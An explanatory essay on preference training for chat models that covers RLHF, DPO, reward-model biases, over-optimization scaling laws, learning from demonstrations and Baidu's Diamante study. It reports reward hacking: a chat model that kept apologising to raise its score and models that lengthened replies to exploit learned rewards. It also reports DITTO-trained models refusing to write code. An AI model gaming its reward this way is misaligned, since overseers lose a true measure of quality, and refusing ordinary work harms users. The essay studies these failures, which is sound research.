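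For the cat owner, this means multiplying the starting probabilities by e^0, e^1 and e^2 when β is 1, or by e^0, e^2 and e^4 when β is 0.5, then rescaling the results to sum to 1.

| Method | A | B | C | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Best-of-4 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 1.21 |
| RLHF, β = 1 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 1.06 |
| RLHF, β = 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 1.59 |

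Comparisons can thus turn the reply that only one annotator in ten wrote into the most common one. With real language, though, nobody can calculate Z(x) because it is a sum over every possible reply, so PPO has to approach the optimum by trial and error.

### DPO: skipping the reward model

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to avoid both the trial and error and the separate reward model. They start from the formula for π*, take logarithms and solve for the score:

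$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log Z(x) + \log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big].$$

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two scores for the same message. Z(x) is the same for both replies, so it cancels. Putting the difference into the reward model's loss, with the trainable model π_θ in place of π*, gives the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho(y_w) - \beta \log \rho(y_l)\big), \qquad \rho(y) = \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,/\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x).$$

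Here ρ(y) is the factor by which training has changed the probability of reply y.

We can check this against the table. At β = 1, C rises from 0.10 to 0.343, a log ratio of 1.23, and A falls from 0.60 to 0.279, a log ratio of −0.77. These differ by 2.00, which equals the gap between their scores.

Each training step raises the probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser, with a larger change when the model ranks the pair in the wrong order. When Rafailov and colleagues left out this weighting, the model could degenerate. DPO matched or beat PPO on summarisation and single-turn dialogue, using models of up to 6 billion parameters. It is also much simpler to run, since the model doesn't have to write replies during training.

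The loss depends only on how the two replies' probabilities change relative to each other, so both replies can become less likely as long as the rejected one's probability falls faster. Researchers have often seen this. The lost probability goes to other replies, possibly including some that no annotator has judged.

DPO's built-in scores also differ from those of a separate reward model. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained both kinds of model on the same comparisons, starting from the same six language models. The separate reward models generally ranked paraphrased or translated replies more accurately. The researchers explain that DPO's scores depend on the probabilities of particular words, so learning that one wording is good may not help with another wording of the same advice. DPO's scores did as well or better on maths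 and code, which were new subjects for both kinds of model.

### Replies that nobody compared

Annotators comparing replies can only rank the ones on the screen. If both drafts tell the cat owner that cats shed in spring, the annotator can choose the friendlier one but can't suggest brushing. Training has a similar limit. Best-of-N can't return a reply that the model never samples, and RLHF multiplies the probabilities the model started with. If an excellent fourth reply had a score of 4 and a starting probability of one in a million, the formula at β = 0.5 would raise its probability relative to A by a factor of about 3,000, but it would still come up less than once in 2,000 replies.

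Learning to judge is also different from learning to write. Razin and colleagues trained a language model on pairs of right and wrong answers to a puzzle, which was to find a round trip through a network that visits every point once. The model learned to tell right routes from wrong ones with 99.3% accuracy on new networks, but when asked to write a route, it did not produce a single correct one. Conversation is a much more forgiving task, but a model may still learn which jokes people like without learning to write them.

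### Length and style

Reward models often learn to favour long replies, partly because length is an easy way to predict which reply was preferred. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) examines training pairs in which the preferred reply comes from a larger model and the rejected one from a smaller model. With two models from Alibaba's Qwen family, the preferred reply was longer in about 82% of pairs, typically by about 510 characters. In another dataset the figure was 55%, so how well length predicts the preferred reply depends on how developers build the pairs.

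Longer replies are sometimes better. Raters strongly preferred BlenderBot with a minimum reply length, and a reply to the cat owner that adds a question is both longer and better. A preference for length becomes a bias when extra words raise the score without making people like the reply more. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) looked for such cases using pairs of replies that differ in one surface feature, such as wordiness. On average, these features correlated at +0.36 with the preferences of trained models and −0.12 with those of people. Training had evidently turned some patterns in the data into preferences that people do not share.

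Besides length, *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists the number of paragraphs, exclamation marks, bold text and words shared with the question among these features. Human raters also have biases, such as preferring replies that agree with them, which can teach a model to flatter.

These biases are difficult to remove. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school maths. Each model had to choose between a wrong answer and a correct one, which was either concise (171 words on average) or padded (477 words). The oldest model did much better when the correct answer was padded. Several newer ones, whose developers had selected training data to avoid a preference for length, did worse when it was padded, because they penalised long answers even when the short one was wrong. All five also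 penalised hedging. Their accuracy fell by 22.6% on average when the correct answer began with an admission of uncertainty.

Fein and colleagues then found a pattern in each network's internal activity that distinguished padded answers from concise ones, and subtracted it before the network calculated its score. This reduced the length bias without lowering accuracy. The same method worked for hedging, but it did not work well for flattery or for a bias toward the writing style of particular language models. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) warns that when developers correct a single bias, training may exploit another.

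### Over-optimization

A small bias in a reward model becomes a serious problem when a system searches hard for high scores. To see how, return to the best-of-N example, where one reply in five is good, and add a flaw to the scorer. Suppose one reply in a hundred is bad but has some feature, perhaps a string of exclamation marks, that earns it the top score. The user gets a good reply only if the samples include a good one and none of these, which has a probability of

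$$0.99^N - 0.79^N.$$

The figure is 57% for four samples, peaks at 83% for fourteen, then drops to 37% for a hundred and almost zero for a thousand. Meanwhile the average score keeps rising, so a developer who watched only the score would think the system was still improving.

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a case of over-optimization in which a reward model had accidentally learned to give high scores to apologies. The chat model kept apologising because this raised its scores, until training collapsed.

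Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the quality of replies changes as a chat model is optimised further against a reward model. This would have taken an enormous number of human judgements, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They labelled 100,000 pairs of replies with it, trained smaller reward models on the labels, and optimised the chat model against the smaller ones. The gold score, their measure of true quality, rose at first and then fell, while the smaller models' scores kept rising.

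The researchers plotted the gold score R against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. For best-of-N, the divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N, or about 1.8 for sixteen samples and 5.9 for a thousand. The curves fitted

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b \log d),$$

where a describes the early gain and b the later damage. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = a/2b, and by twice that distance the whole gain has gone. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

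Larger reward models gave higher peaks and less damage. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, the reward models were barely better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved results, but training four times on the same ones did not. The size of the chat model had little effect on where the peak came.

How much optimisation can a given number of comparisons support? Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, give the most precise answer so far. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and up to 8,192 samples per message. For each number of comparisons M they recorded the gold score at its peak. The best gain over the starting model closely followed

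$$\text{peak gain} \approx a + b\sqrt{\log M},$$

with constants a and b fitted afresh. Growth this slow makes sense if improving a model is like picking the best of many random draws. The highest of n draws from a bell curve also rises roughly with the square root of log n, and more comparisons let the system choose reliably among more candidates. On this curve, going from 300,000 comparisons to 3 million would add only about 30% as much as going from 600 to 300,000 did.

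The pattern held in a version of the experiment where 33.6% of the labels contradicted the gold scores, which is close to the rate of disagreement between Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers. Random errors like these partly cancel out, but a bias shared by all raters would not, and experiments with a gold model can't show what happens when people prefer the wrong reply. About a third of the messages were about coding, so the exact numbers may not carry over to casual chat.

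Bai and colleagues found similar evidence with human comparisons. They split Anthropic's data in half and trained a reward model on each half, then trained a chat model against one reward model and scored its replies with both. The scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples, after which the reward model used in training gave higher scores. Over-optimization is also a likely reason that V12, a version of a Meta chatbot, failed with real users.

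DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but it has much the same problem. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of three sizes with DPO and two related methods. As the models moved further from their starting point, their win rates on a summarisation task rose and then fell. With a weak KL constraint, models often did best after only a quarter of the training data. Smaller models relied more on length, and correcting for length did not prevent the decline.

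A stronger KL penalty is the obvious safeguard, but researchers disagree about how much it helps. Gao and colleagues found that it had the same effect as stopping training earlier and did not improve the gold score at any given KL distance. Bai and colleagues set the penalty so low that they thought it might be unnecessary. But *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) reports that training was stable with a well-tuned penalty and over-optimized without a reference model. These findings are compatible if the penalty mainly keeps the model from moving too far from the reference model. A developer who can measure real quality can stop training when it peaks, but the peak is hard to predict. In the same study, a KL divergence that two models tolerated led to severe over-optimization in a third.

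Fresh comparisons address the cause more directly. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic had crowdworkers compare replies from their newest chat models, added these comparisons to the old ones, and retrained both the reward model and the chat model about once a week. To check that the benefit didn't come just from more data, they trained one model on 44,000 early comparisons and another on an equally large mixture of early and later ones. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second model.

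However, new comparisons become less informative as the replies improve. The final reward model predicted the crowdworkers' choice 74% of the time for replies from the earliest chat model, 70% for best-of-N replies, and 67% for replies from the weekly models. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) likewise reports that repeated retraining slows over-optimization but brings smaller gains each time.

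## How much each kind of feedback tells the model

Information theory gives a rough way to compare a written reply with a choice between drafts. An outcome that had a probability of p carries

$$-\log_2 p$$

bits of information. A fair coin toss carries 1 bit, and a result that everyone could predict carries none. The training loss for demonstrations measures the same thing in different units, and dividing it by ln 2 (about 0.69) gives bits. In the earlier example the model gave the word "Try" a probability of 5%, so that word carried 4.3 bits.

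| Feedback | Possible outcomes | Information |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the better of two replies | 2 | at most 1 bit |
| Choosing the best of seven | 7 | at most 2.8 bits |
| Ranking all seven | 5,040 | at most 12.3 bits |
| Writing a reply of 14 tokens | practically unlimited | 42 bits, assuming 3 per token |

A ranking of seven replies gives 21 pairwise comparisons, but it carries far fewer than 21 bits because some comparisons follow from others. If C ranks above B and B ranks above A, then C must rank above A.

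Real comparisons usually carry less information than these limits. If a reward model already gives C an 88% chance of beating A, the annotator's choice provides an expected 0.53 bits. Inconsistency reduces the information further: a judgement that matches the person's usual preference 80% of the time, as in the earlier example of repeated comparisons, carries at most 0.28 bits about that preference.

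Three bits per token means the model typically gave the writer's token a probability of one in eight. On that assumption, Anthropic's 118,000 helpfulness comparisons carry no more information than 2,800 short replies.

Much of the information in a written reply concerns its wording. Suppose 1,000 people answer a post about a shedding cat, and 500 of them give useful advice, each in different words. Each of those 500 replies has a probability of one in 1,000, so it carries about 10 bits. One bit separates advice from the other half of the replies, and the other nine identify the exact wording. Someone who chooses a piece of advice over "same here" also provides up to one bit about whether to give advice, so the choice can be as informative on that point, even though the written reply carries about ten times as much information in total. The choice also shows what a person liked, whereas the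 written reply shows only what one person wrote.

Wording matters because it includes tone, humour and the choice of advice. A comparison provides a single bit, which may reflect something trivial, such as length.

### Why judging may be easier than writing

The argument for comparisons is that people can often recognise a better reply than they would write themselves. This is how a model trained on comparisons could write better Reddit summaries than the people it first learned to imitate.

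Judging may also be easier for a neural network to learn. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a maze. A network that judges routes only has to learn that a good one reaches the goal without crossing a wall, while a network that finds routes has to learn which way to go at every point. Researchers call this difference the generation-verification gap.

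It is unclear whether the information in comparisons explains the success of RLHF. A reward model gets all its information about people's preferences from the comparisons, so it can't contain more than they do. Sampling new replies during reinforcement learning doesn't add any either, because the reward model scores those replies and no person sees them. DPO trains the chat model directly on the same comparisons, without a reward model or reinforcement learning. If anything, RLHF's two extra steps should lose some of the information in the comparisons.

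Swamy and colleagues prove that RLHF and DPO produce the same model under ideal conditions. The main condition is that the reward model and the chat model can represent exactly the same scoring rules, where the chat model scores a reply by summing its log-probabilities for the tokens. Training must also find the best possible solution. The simplest version of the proof replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for varied replies. With the penalty, RLHF matches DPO as long as the chat model can represent the best solution.

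This is because the formula for the optimum of the RLHF objective pairs each set of scores with one best chat model. Finding the scores that best fit the comparisons is therefore the same as finding the chat model that best fits them.

### Why reinforcement learning still wins

In practice, though, the two methods gave different results. Swamy and colleagues tested them on summaries of Reddit posts, not on dialogue, with GPT-4o as the judge. They trained one model with ordinary DPO on human comparisons. For the other method, online DPO, they trained a reward model on the same comparisons, sampled 25 summaries of each post from the chat model, and used the highest- and lowest-scoring summaries as a new pair for DPO. Both methods used the same starting model, training algorithm and settings. Online DPO's win rate was about 10 to 12 percentage points higher, and this gap stayed roughly constant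 as they changed the number of human comparisons. Online DPO also improved a model that had already been through ordinary DPO.

The researchers then tested several possible explanations. One was that extra samples make the optimisation easier, but nearly tripling the number of posts barely helped. Another was that reward models make better use of varied data, but online DPO still improved the DPO-trained model when all the training summaries came from a single model. A third was that reward models cope better with unfamiliar replies. They did, but they were also more accurate on familiar ones, which needs explaining too.

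The best-supported explanation was the generation-verification gap. On this view, limited data is enough for a reward model to learn a fairly simple rule for judging responses, and reinforcement learning then searches only the chat models that are best under some simple rule. Ordinary DPO has to search all chat models, including many that fit the comparisons but are best only under complicated rules.

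If this is right, the advantage should disappear when judging is no easier than writing. Swamy and colleagues tested this on two tasks. In one, the summaries were only two words long, and online DPO improved the win rate by about one point at most. In the other, they replaced human judgement with ROUGE-L, a score that counts the words a summary shares, in order, with a human-written reference, and online DPO brought no improvement. A network that predicted this score perfectly would have to encode the reference summaries, so it could also generate them. Reward models much smaller than the chat model also chose summaries about as well as full-sized ones, which suggests that judging summaries is simpler than writing them.

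Razin and colleagues cast doubt on part of this account. If DPO's built-in scores were less accurate because the model must learn to write as well as judge, they should do especially badly where writing is much harder. In the round-trip puzzle, however, they were slightly more accurate than a separate reward model's, even though the DPO-trained model never wrote a correct route. The researchers also prove that a model can score every right answer at least δ above every wrong one while the total probability of right answers rises by a factor of at most

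$$e^{\delta/\beta}.$$

When δ/β = 2, the factor is 7.4, so a model that starts with a one-in-a-billion chance of writing a correct answer will still almost never write one.

The researchers blame DPO's dependence on particular words instead. In one experiment, they trained DPO models and separate reward models to prefer replies that agreed with a statement over replies that disagreed, using four hand-written versions of each. Both kinds of model ranked all the original replies correctly. When the researchers paraphrased the replies, the reward models still ranked all of them correctly, but DPO's scores were right only about 2% of the time, far worse than guessing. The cause is similar to what happened in the earlier training step, where raising the probability of "Try" lowered that of "Brush", an equally good alternative.

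This explanation also fits the ROUGE-L result, because ROUGE-L counts only exact words. It is less clear why the explanation would apply to two-word summaries. Swamy and colleagues tested their account only on summaries, but it has some support from conversation. When Razin and colleagues trained both kinds of model on general chat, DPO's scores also did worse on paraphrased replies.

### Turning a demonstration into comparisons

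A developer can turn a demonstration into a comparison by sampling a reply from the model and assuming that the person's reply is better. Diamante's implied comparisons rely on the same assumption. SPIN, a training method from 2024, builds a whole dataset of comparisons by pairing each demonstration with a reply from the model.

Such pairs need not teach the model anything that imitation would not. Suppose each training step raises the log-probability of the demonstration and lowers that of the model's own reply by equal amounts. The second part has no effect on average, because

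$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y) = \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

The probabilities of all possible replies add up to one, so lowering each reply's probability in proportion to how often the reply appears changes nothing. Swamy and colleagues use this argument to prove that a simplified version of SPIN is equivalent to SFT. The result does not apply to DPO's loss, because that loss gives more weight to pairs that the model ranks wrongly.

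Shaikh, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback*, use the idea to teach a model one person's writing style from fewer than ten examples. Their method, DITTO, works as follows:

1. Fine-tune the model briefly on the demonstrations.
2. Sample several replies to each demonstration's prompt from the current model, and keep those from earlier rounds.
3. Assume that the person's text is better than the current model's replies, and that these are better than replies from earlier versions. In each training batch, 70% of the comparisons pair a demonstration with a reply from the current model, 20% pair a demonstration with an older reply, and 10% pair a newer reply with an older one.
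4. Train on these comparisons with DPO, keeping the model from step 1 as the reference, then go back to step 2.

Each round samples ten replies for each of seven demonstrations, which gives 70 comparisons between a demonstration and a new reply, or 280 after four rounds, without anyone judging a pair. A round is not guaranteed to improve the model, but the researchers found that it usually did.

DITTO was tested on emails, blog posts and news articles by 20 authors, using a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model trained on seven texts from each. GPT-4 judged which method's output sounded more like the author. DITTO won 77% of its contests on average, SFT 65%, and GPT-4 with the same seven texts in its prompt 59%. SPIN, which its developers designed for thousands of demonstrations, won 57%.

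On the emails and blog posts, DITTO's win rate fell from 70.1% to 57.3% when the researchers sampled all the model's replies at the start instead of resampling them during training. It fell to 45.8% when they replaced the reference model after each round, as SPIN does, probably because the model then overfitted the few examples.

A user study gave similar results with human judges. Sixteen people, many of them PhD students, each wrote four emails, usually by editing a draft from GPT-4, and changed nearly half of the draft on average. They later compared emails for new tasks without knowing which method had produced them. DITTO won 68.8% of its comparisons, SFT won 55.5%, and GPT-4 won 46.9% with prompts that the participants had written themselves, so demonstrating what they wanted worked better than describing it in a prompt.

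In an experiment by Shaikh and colleagues, one of the researchers provided four demonstrations and also judged 500 pairs of outputs from the original Mistral model. Training on all 500 comparisons worked much less well than using DITTO with the four demonstrations. The comparisons helped more when the pairs came from a model already fine-tuned on the demonstrations, but matching DITTO would still have taken more than 500. Shaikh and colleagues explain that the original model's outputs were all unlike the researcher's writing, so choosing among them revealed little about it.

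The bit counts are consistent with this result. Four emails of 100 tokens each would carry about 1,200 bits at 3 bits per token, while 500 comparisons carry at most 500. The bits about wording are also useful in this task, because the goal is to copy one person's style. One writer's habits matter less for a chatbot that serves the general public, so the advantage of demonstrations might be much smaller there. The test also involved only one person and 20 pairs of outputs per win rate.

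DITTO's narrow training often made models refuse to write computer programs, and one replied that it had no idea how to write code.

### Learning a reward from demonstrations alone

DITTO never trains a separate reward model, but demonstrations can also be used to train one. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward under which the demonstrated behaviour would be the best choice. It usually involves studying the examples and trying out new behaviour, and the second step can be difficult for a robot in unpredictable surroundings. Sun and van der Schaar (2025) point out in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* that this step is easier with language, because choosing a token just adds it to the text. A model can therefore produce as many trial replies as it needs, and only the reward is unknown.

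Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, look for the reward whose best chat model makes the demonstrations most probable. From the RLHF formula with β = 1, the log-probability of a demonstration under that chat model is

$$\log \pi^*(y \mid x) = \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + r_\phi(x,y) - \log Z(x).$$

Differentiating with respect to the reward model's parameters and averaging over the demonstrations gives

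$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{demonstrations}}\big[\nabla_\phi r_\phi\big] - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi^*}\big[\nabla_\phi r_\phi\big].$$

A training step therefore raises the scores of the demonstrations and lowers those of the chat model's own replies. In practice, the researchers use the ordinary reward-model loss, with the demonstration as the preferred reply and the chat model's reply as the rejected one. They then train the chat model on the new scores, sample new replies from it, and repeat.

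If the reward model could assign any set of scores, this procedure would produce the same chat model as imitation. For the cat owner, the two averages cancel once the chat model gives A, B and C 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, as the annotators did. The demonstrations don't show that all ten annotators prefer C, so the chat model can't learn this from them. Any improvement over SFT must come from something else, such as a reward model that learns simple rules and applies them to new messages, or training on the chat model's own replies.

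Zeng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on UltraChat, a dataset of conversations. Two rounds of training raised its score on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations marked out of 10, from 5.37 to 6.60. With SPIN, the score reached 6.16 after one round but fell to 3.29 after two. The learned reward model chose the better of two replies 69.8% of the time on a public benchmark, up from 55.9% for the starting model. On the benchmark's safety questions, however, its accuracy fell from 62.2% to 48.9%, slightly worse than guessing.

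In a separate summarisation experiment, a small model learned from demonstrations written by a larger model. The method raised the small model's win rate against the larger one from 24% to 33%. The larger model had already learned from human comparisons through RLHF, so its summaries reflected people's preferences.

Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Rewarding PPO*, avoid training a reward model altogether. They fine-tune a model on demonstrations and use the change in its probabilities as the reward:

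$$r(x,y) = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{pretrained}}(y \mid x)}.$$

Replies that became more probable during fine-tuning get a high score, and PPO then trains the model to make such replies even more probable. The PPO stage needs only prompts, which are much easier to collect than good replies.

Suppose the pretrained model gave the cat owner replies A, B and C 80%, 15% and 5% of the time, and SFT changed these rates to 60%, 30% and 10%. A became 0.75 times as likely, and B and C became twice as likely. With β = 1 and the SFT model as the reference, the optimum multiplies the SFT probabilities by these factors again and rescales them, which gives 36%, 48% and 16%. The dull reply, A, is now less common than it was among the annotators. However, the method has no data showing that people dislike A. It treats every change made by fine-tuning as an improvement, so if the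 demonstrations had taught the model to change the subject, the model would now do so even more often.

On a Mistral model, Self-Rewarding PPO raised the average score across four benchmarks from 29.96 after SFT to 32.43. SPIN scored 28.29, and continuing SFT lowered the average to 24.22, mainly because the model got worse at school maths. Three of the benchmarks test instruction following, maths and graduate-level science. The fourth, AlpacaEval, is the closest to conversation, and the length-corrected win rate on it rose from 9.0% to 12.5%. Zhang and colleagues warn that poor demonstrations or overfitting during SFT make the reward less reliable on new prompts. The reward's formula is also the same kind of ratio as DPO's built-in score, so it may have the weakness with paraphrases that Razin and colleagues found.

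A more recent method, PARED, bases the reward on only eight numbers. In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026) describe each reply by its length, five topic proportions, and scores for helpfulness and harmlessness from another language model. A simple classifier uses these numbers to learn to distinguish demonstrations from the chat model's replies, and the chat model gets a higher reward the more its replies resemble demonstrations. The researchers keep retraining the classifier as the chat model changes.

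The tests of PARED used prompts from Anthropic's chat data, with separate demonstrations for adults and children. The table shows how often an AI judge preferred each version to the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model it started from, excluding ties.

| Training | 4,000 demonstrations | 500 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 79.0% | 57.9% |
| PARED without SFT | 72.1% | 64.6% |
| SFT, then DPO | 82.0% | not reported |
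| SFT, then PARED | 85.8% | 65.5% |

The DPO version treated each demonstration as better than a saved reply from the model. Without SFT first, DPO did not improve the model, and its win rate was 46.9%. PARED's lead over SFT followed by DPO is small, and the 95% confidence intervals overlap. Its lead over SFT alone is clear with 4,000 demonstrations, but with 500 the intervals barely overlap.

A chat model can over-optimize learned rewards of this kind too. When Wiliński and colleagues stopped retraining the classifier, the chat model learned to write longer replies, which scored higher. Its average reply grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, although the demonstrations averaged 532, and its win rate dropped to 58.1%. With retraining, replies stayed near 648 tokens. A reward model trained once on human comparisons can't be updated in this way without new judgements, whereas PARED can reuse the same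 demonstrations to retrain its classifier against each new version of the chat model.

PARED's reward also uses more than demonstrations, because two of its eight numbers are quality scores from another model. With Qwen, maximising those two scores directly after SFT gave a win rate of 73.8%, lower than PARED's, so the demonstrations added something useful. With a Gemma model, maximising the scores directly did better than PARED, at 75.9% against 61.8%. GPT-5.1 wrote all the demonstrations in these tests, so the results show how well the method copies a strong model. People's own replies might be harder to learn from.

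## Collecting both at once: the Diamante experiment

DITTO assumes that a person's text is better than the model's output, although the person never saw that output. In the Diamante study, Lu and colleagues showed annotators a chatbot's drafts and had them build conversations from these. They recorded both the reply each annotator settled on and the drafts the annotator passed over.

The drafts came from PLATO-XL, a Baidu model with 11 billion parameters. Bao, He and colleagues (2021) had trained it on 1.2 billion replies from Chinese social media. A model trained on comment threads tends to confuse the many people taking part, so they marked which earlier lines came from the person now replying. Before Diamante, Baidu had not fine-tuned PLATO-XL on purpose-written conversations or on judgements of its replies.

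### Seven drafts and one reply

An annotator wrote an opening line on any topic, and PLATO-XL sampled seven candidate replies. The annotator could select one unchanged, revise the best one, or write a new reply if none was suitable. The reply was added to the conversation, PLATO-XL generated seven candidates for the next turn, and this continued for at least seven rounds. The annotator appears to have supplied both speakers' lines, so the dialogue is more like a script by one writer than a conversation between two people.

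In the paper's example, a cat owner worries because the cat eats its own hairballs. The drafts include "My cat eats hairballs, too", a question about the cat's age, and suggestions of a vet or hairball remedies. In the final reply, the annotator recommends the remedies and adds that the habit is not a big problem.

A vendor recruited the 147 annotators, who had to pass an admission test. Data experts then reviewed every conversation and removed any that at least one of them objected to. This left 6,838 conversations with 98,115 lines, or about 14 lines each, so most annotators must have stopped at or near the minimum. They selected a draft for 18% of the lines, revised one for 41% and wrote 41% themselves.

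Without the openings, there are about 91,000 replies. The annotator presumably preferred each one to the six or seven drafts they passed over, which gives around 620,000 implied comparisons without extra annotation. These carry far less information than 620,000 separate judgements would. The annotator made only one decision per turn, to take one of the seven drafts or none of them, and a decision with eight outcomes carries at most 3 bits.

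### One network that writes and scores

Lu and colleagues train on a ranking of three replies to the same conversation c. The annotator's final reply, r_H, ranks above one of the model's drafts, r_M, and both rank above r_R, a reply drawn at random from the dataset. No annotator judged r_R, but it can be ranked last because a reply from another conversation will nearly always be off topic.

An extra layer on PLATO-XL's network turns each reply into a single score, s. The preference loss applies the Bradley-Terry formula to all three pairs:

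$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PE}} = -\tfrac{1}{3}\big[\log\sigma(s_H - s_M) + \log\sigma(s_H - s_R) + \log\sigma(s_M - s_R)\big].$$

Suppose the scores are 2 for the annotator's reply, 1 for the draft and −1 for the random reply. The gap is 1 between the annotator's reply and the draft, 3 between the annotator's reply and the random reply, and 2 between the draft and the random reply. The losses for these pairs are 0.313, 0.049 and 0.127, which average 0.163. If the network swapped the scores of the annotator's reply and the draft, the average loss would be 0.496. Almost any reply scores better than a random one, so most of the training signal comes from pairs of an annotator's reply and a draft.

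The full loss adds ordinary imitation of the annotator's reply:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p_\theta(r_H \mid c) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{PE}}.$$

The formula gives the two terms equal weight, but their effects are probably unequal. A 14-token reply at 3 bits per token has a negative log-likelihood of about 29, far larger than 0.163, although averaging over tokens would narrow the gap. Lu and colleagues did not try other weights.

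Training made five passes (epochs) through the data. Each pass paired the annotator's reply with a freshly chosen draft and random reply, so the network compared each reply with at most five of its seven drafts. When an annotator had selected a draft unchanged, the researchers did not pair it with itself.

In use, the chatbot samples 20 replies and returns the one with the highest score. This is best-of-20 sampling with the reward model built into the chat model. Scoring a reply takes only one more token of processing. Unlike DPO's loss, the preference loss does not directly raise or lower the probability of any reply. It can influence the sampled replies through the parameters that generation and scoring share, but its most obvious effect is on which reply the user receives.

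### What the raters thought

Lu and colleagues tested the Diamante chatbot, which is PLATO-XL after joint training, in three ways. In the static test, it wrote the next reply in 100 conversations from the test set. In the self-chat test, it talked with itself for five rounds from each of 50 openings. In the third test, Baidu's data specialists talked with it and with four commercial assistants about 20 popular topics, for 7 to 14 rounds each. Three crowdworkers scored each sample from 0 to 2 without knowing which system had produced it, and the majority score counted.

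| Test | Source of replies | Coherence | Informativeness | Safety | Engagingness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | PLATO-XL | 1.73 | 1.61 | 1.87 | 1.56 |
| Static | Annotators | 1.88 | 1.87 | 1.92 | 1.83 |
| Static | Diamante | 1.90 | 1.91 | 1.96 | 1.93 |
| Self-chat | PLATO-XL | 1.788 | 1.624 | 1.788 | 1.240 |
| Self-chat | Demonstrations only | 1.912 | 1.820 | 1.908 | 1.600 |
| Self-chat | Diamante | 1.948 | 1.920 | 1.988 | 1.860 |
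| Human-bot | Tmall Genie | 1.58 | 1.51 | 1.78 | 1.25 |
| Human-bot | Diamante | 1.92 | 1.91 | 1.98 | 1.90 |

Tmall Genie, a smart speaker from Alibaba, was the most engaging of the commercial assistants. Microsoft's XiaoIce scored 1.15 and Apple's Siri 0.75. Agreement among the raters was moderate in all three tests, with a Fleiss' kappa between 0.42 and 0.47. Kappa is 0 when raters agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree.

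Two sample conversations in the paper, which the researchers chose by hand, give some idea of what changed. Both open with a question about the other speaker's favourite food. PLATO-XL replies with a question about whether the questioner is paying, and the conversation turns into banter about poisoned food. The Diamante chatbot replies with hot pot and barbecue, and the conversation moves on to ingredients and dipping sauces.

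The Diamante chatbot beat the assistants at casual conversation by large margins in the human-bot test. But the test did not include plain PLATO-XL, so it does not show how much of this lead was due to human feedback. PLATO-XL may already have been well ahead of the assistants. In an earlier test of the same design, by Bao and colleagues, it scored 1.95 for engagingness, while the best commercial assistant scored 1.40.

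### Where the 50% gain came from

The paper's headline result is a 50% improvement in engagingness, from 1.24 to 1.86 in self-chat. Training on the demonstrations alone raised the score by 0.36, to 1.60, and joint training added 0.26. On these figures, demonstrations account for 58% of the improvement and joint training for the rest.

The percentage depends heavily on how the scale is numbered. If the same three answers had scored 1, 2 and 3 instead of 0, 1 and 2, the averages would be 2.24 and 2.86, a gain of 28%. It also depends on the raters. Bao and colleagues had tested PLATO-XL on 50 self-chats of five rounds, again with three raters each, and it scored 1.94 for engagingness. That is higher than the Diamante chatbot's 1.86 and only 3% short of an improvement to the maximum score of 2. Raters may become stricter once they have seen a better chatbot, or the two tests may have used different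 decoding settings. Either way, comparing scores across the two papers makes little sense.

With 50 conversations per version, it is also uncertain how much each kind of training contributed. If no conversation in the self-chat test scored zero, which gives the smallest possible margin of error, the 95% confidence interval would be about 0.18 to 0.54 for the gain from demonstrations and about 0.09 to 0.43 for the gain from joint training. Both gains are probably real, but the test is not enough to establish which was larger.

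The 2023 ACL version adds better evidence for joint training. Crowdworkers compared self-chats from the two trained models side by side. They preferred the jointly trained model 74% of the time and the demonstrations-only model 4% of the time, with 22% ties. Even if there were only 50 pairs, that would be 37 wins to 2, which is very unlikely to be chance.

The effect of joint training is less clear. The jointly trained version chose its final reply by preference score, whereas the demonstrations-only version chose by probability. Choosing the most probable reply favours dull, common ones, so some of the 0.26 may come from dropping a bad selection rule. Running the jointly trained model with selection by probability would have helped show whether its candidate replies had improved. Having the demonstrations-only model return a random sample would have helped show how much harm selection by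 probability did.

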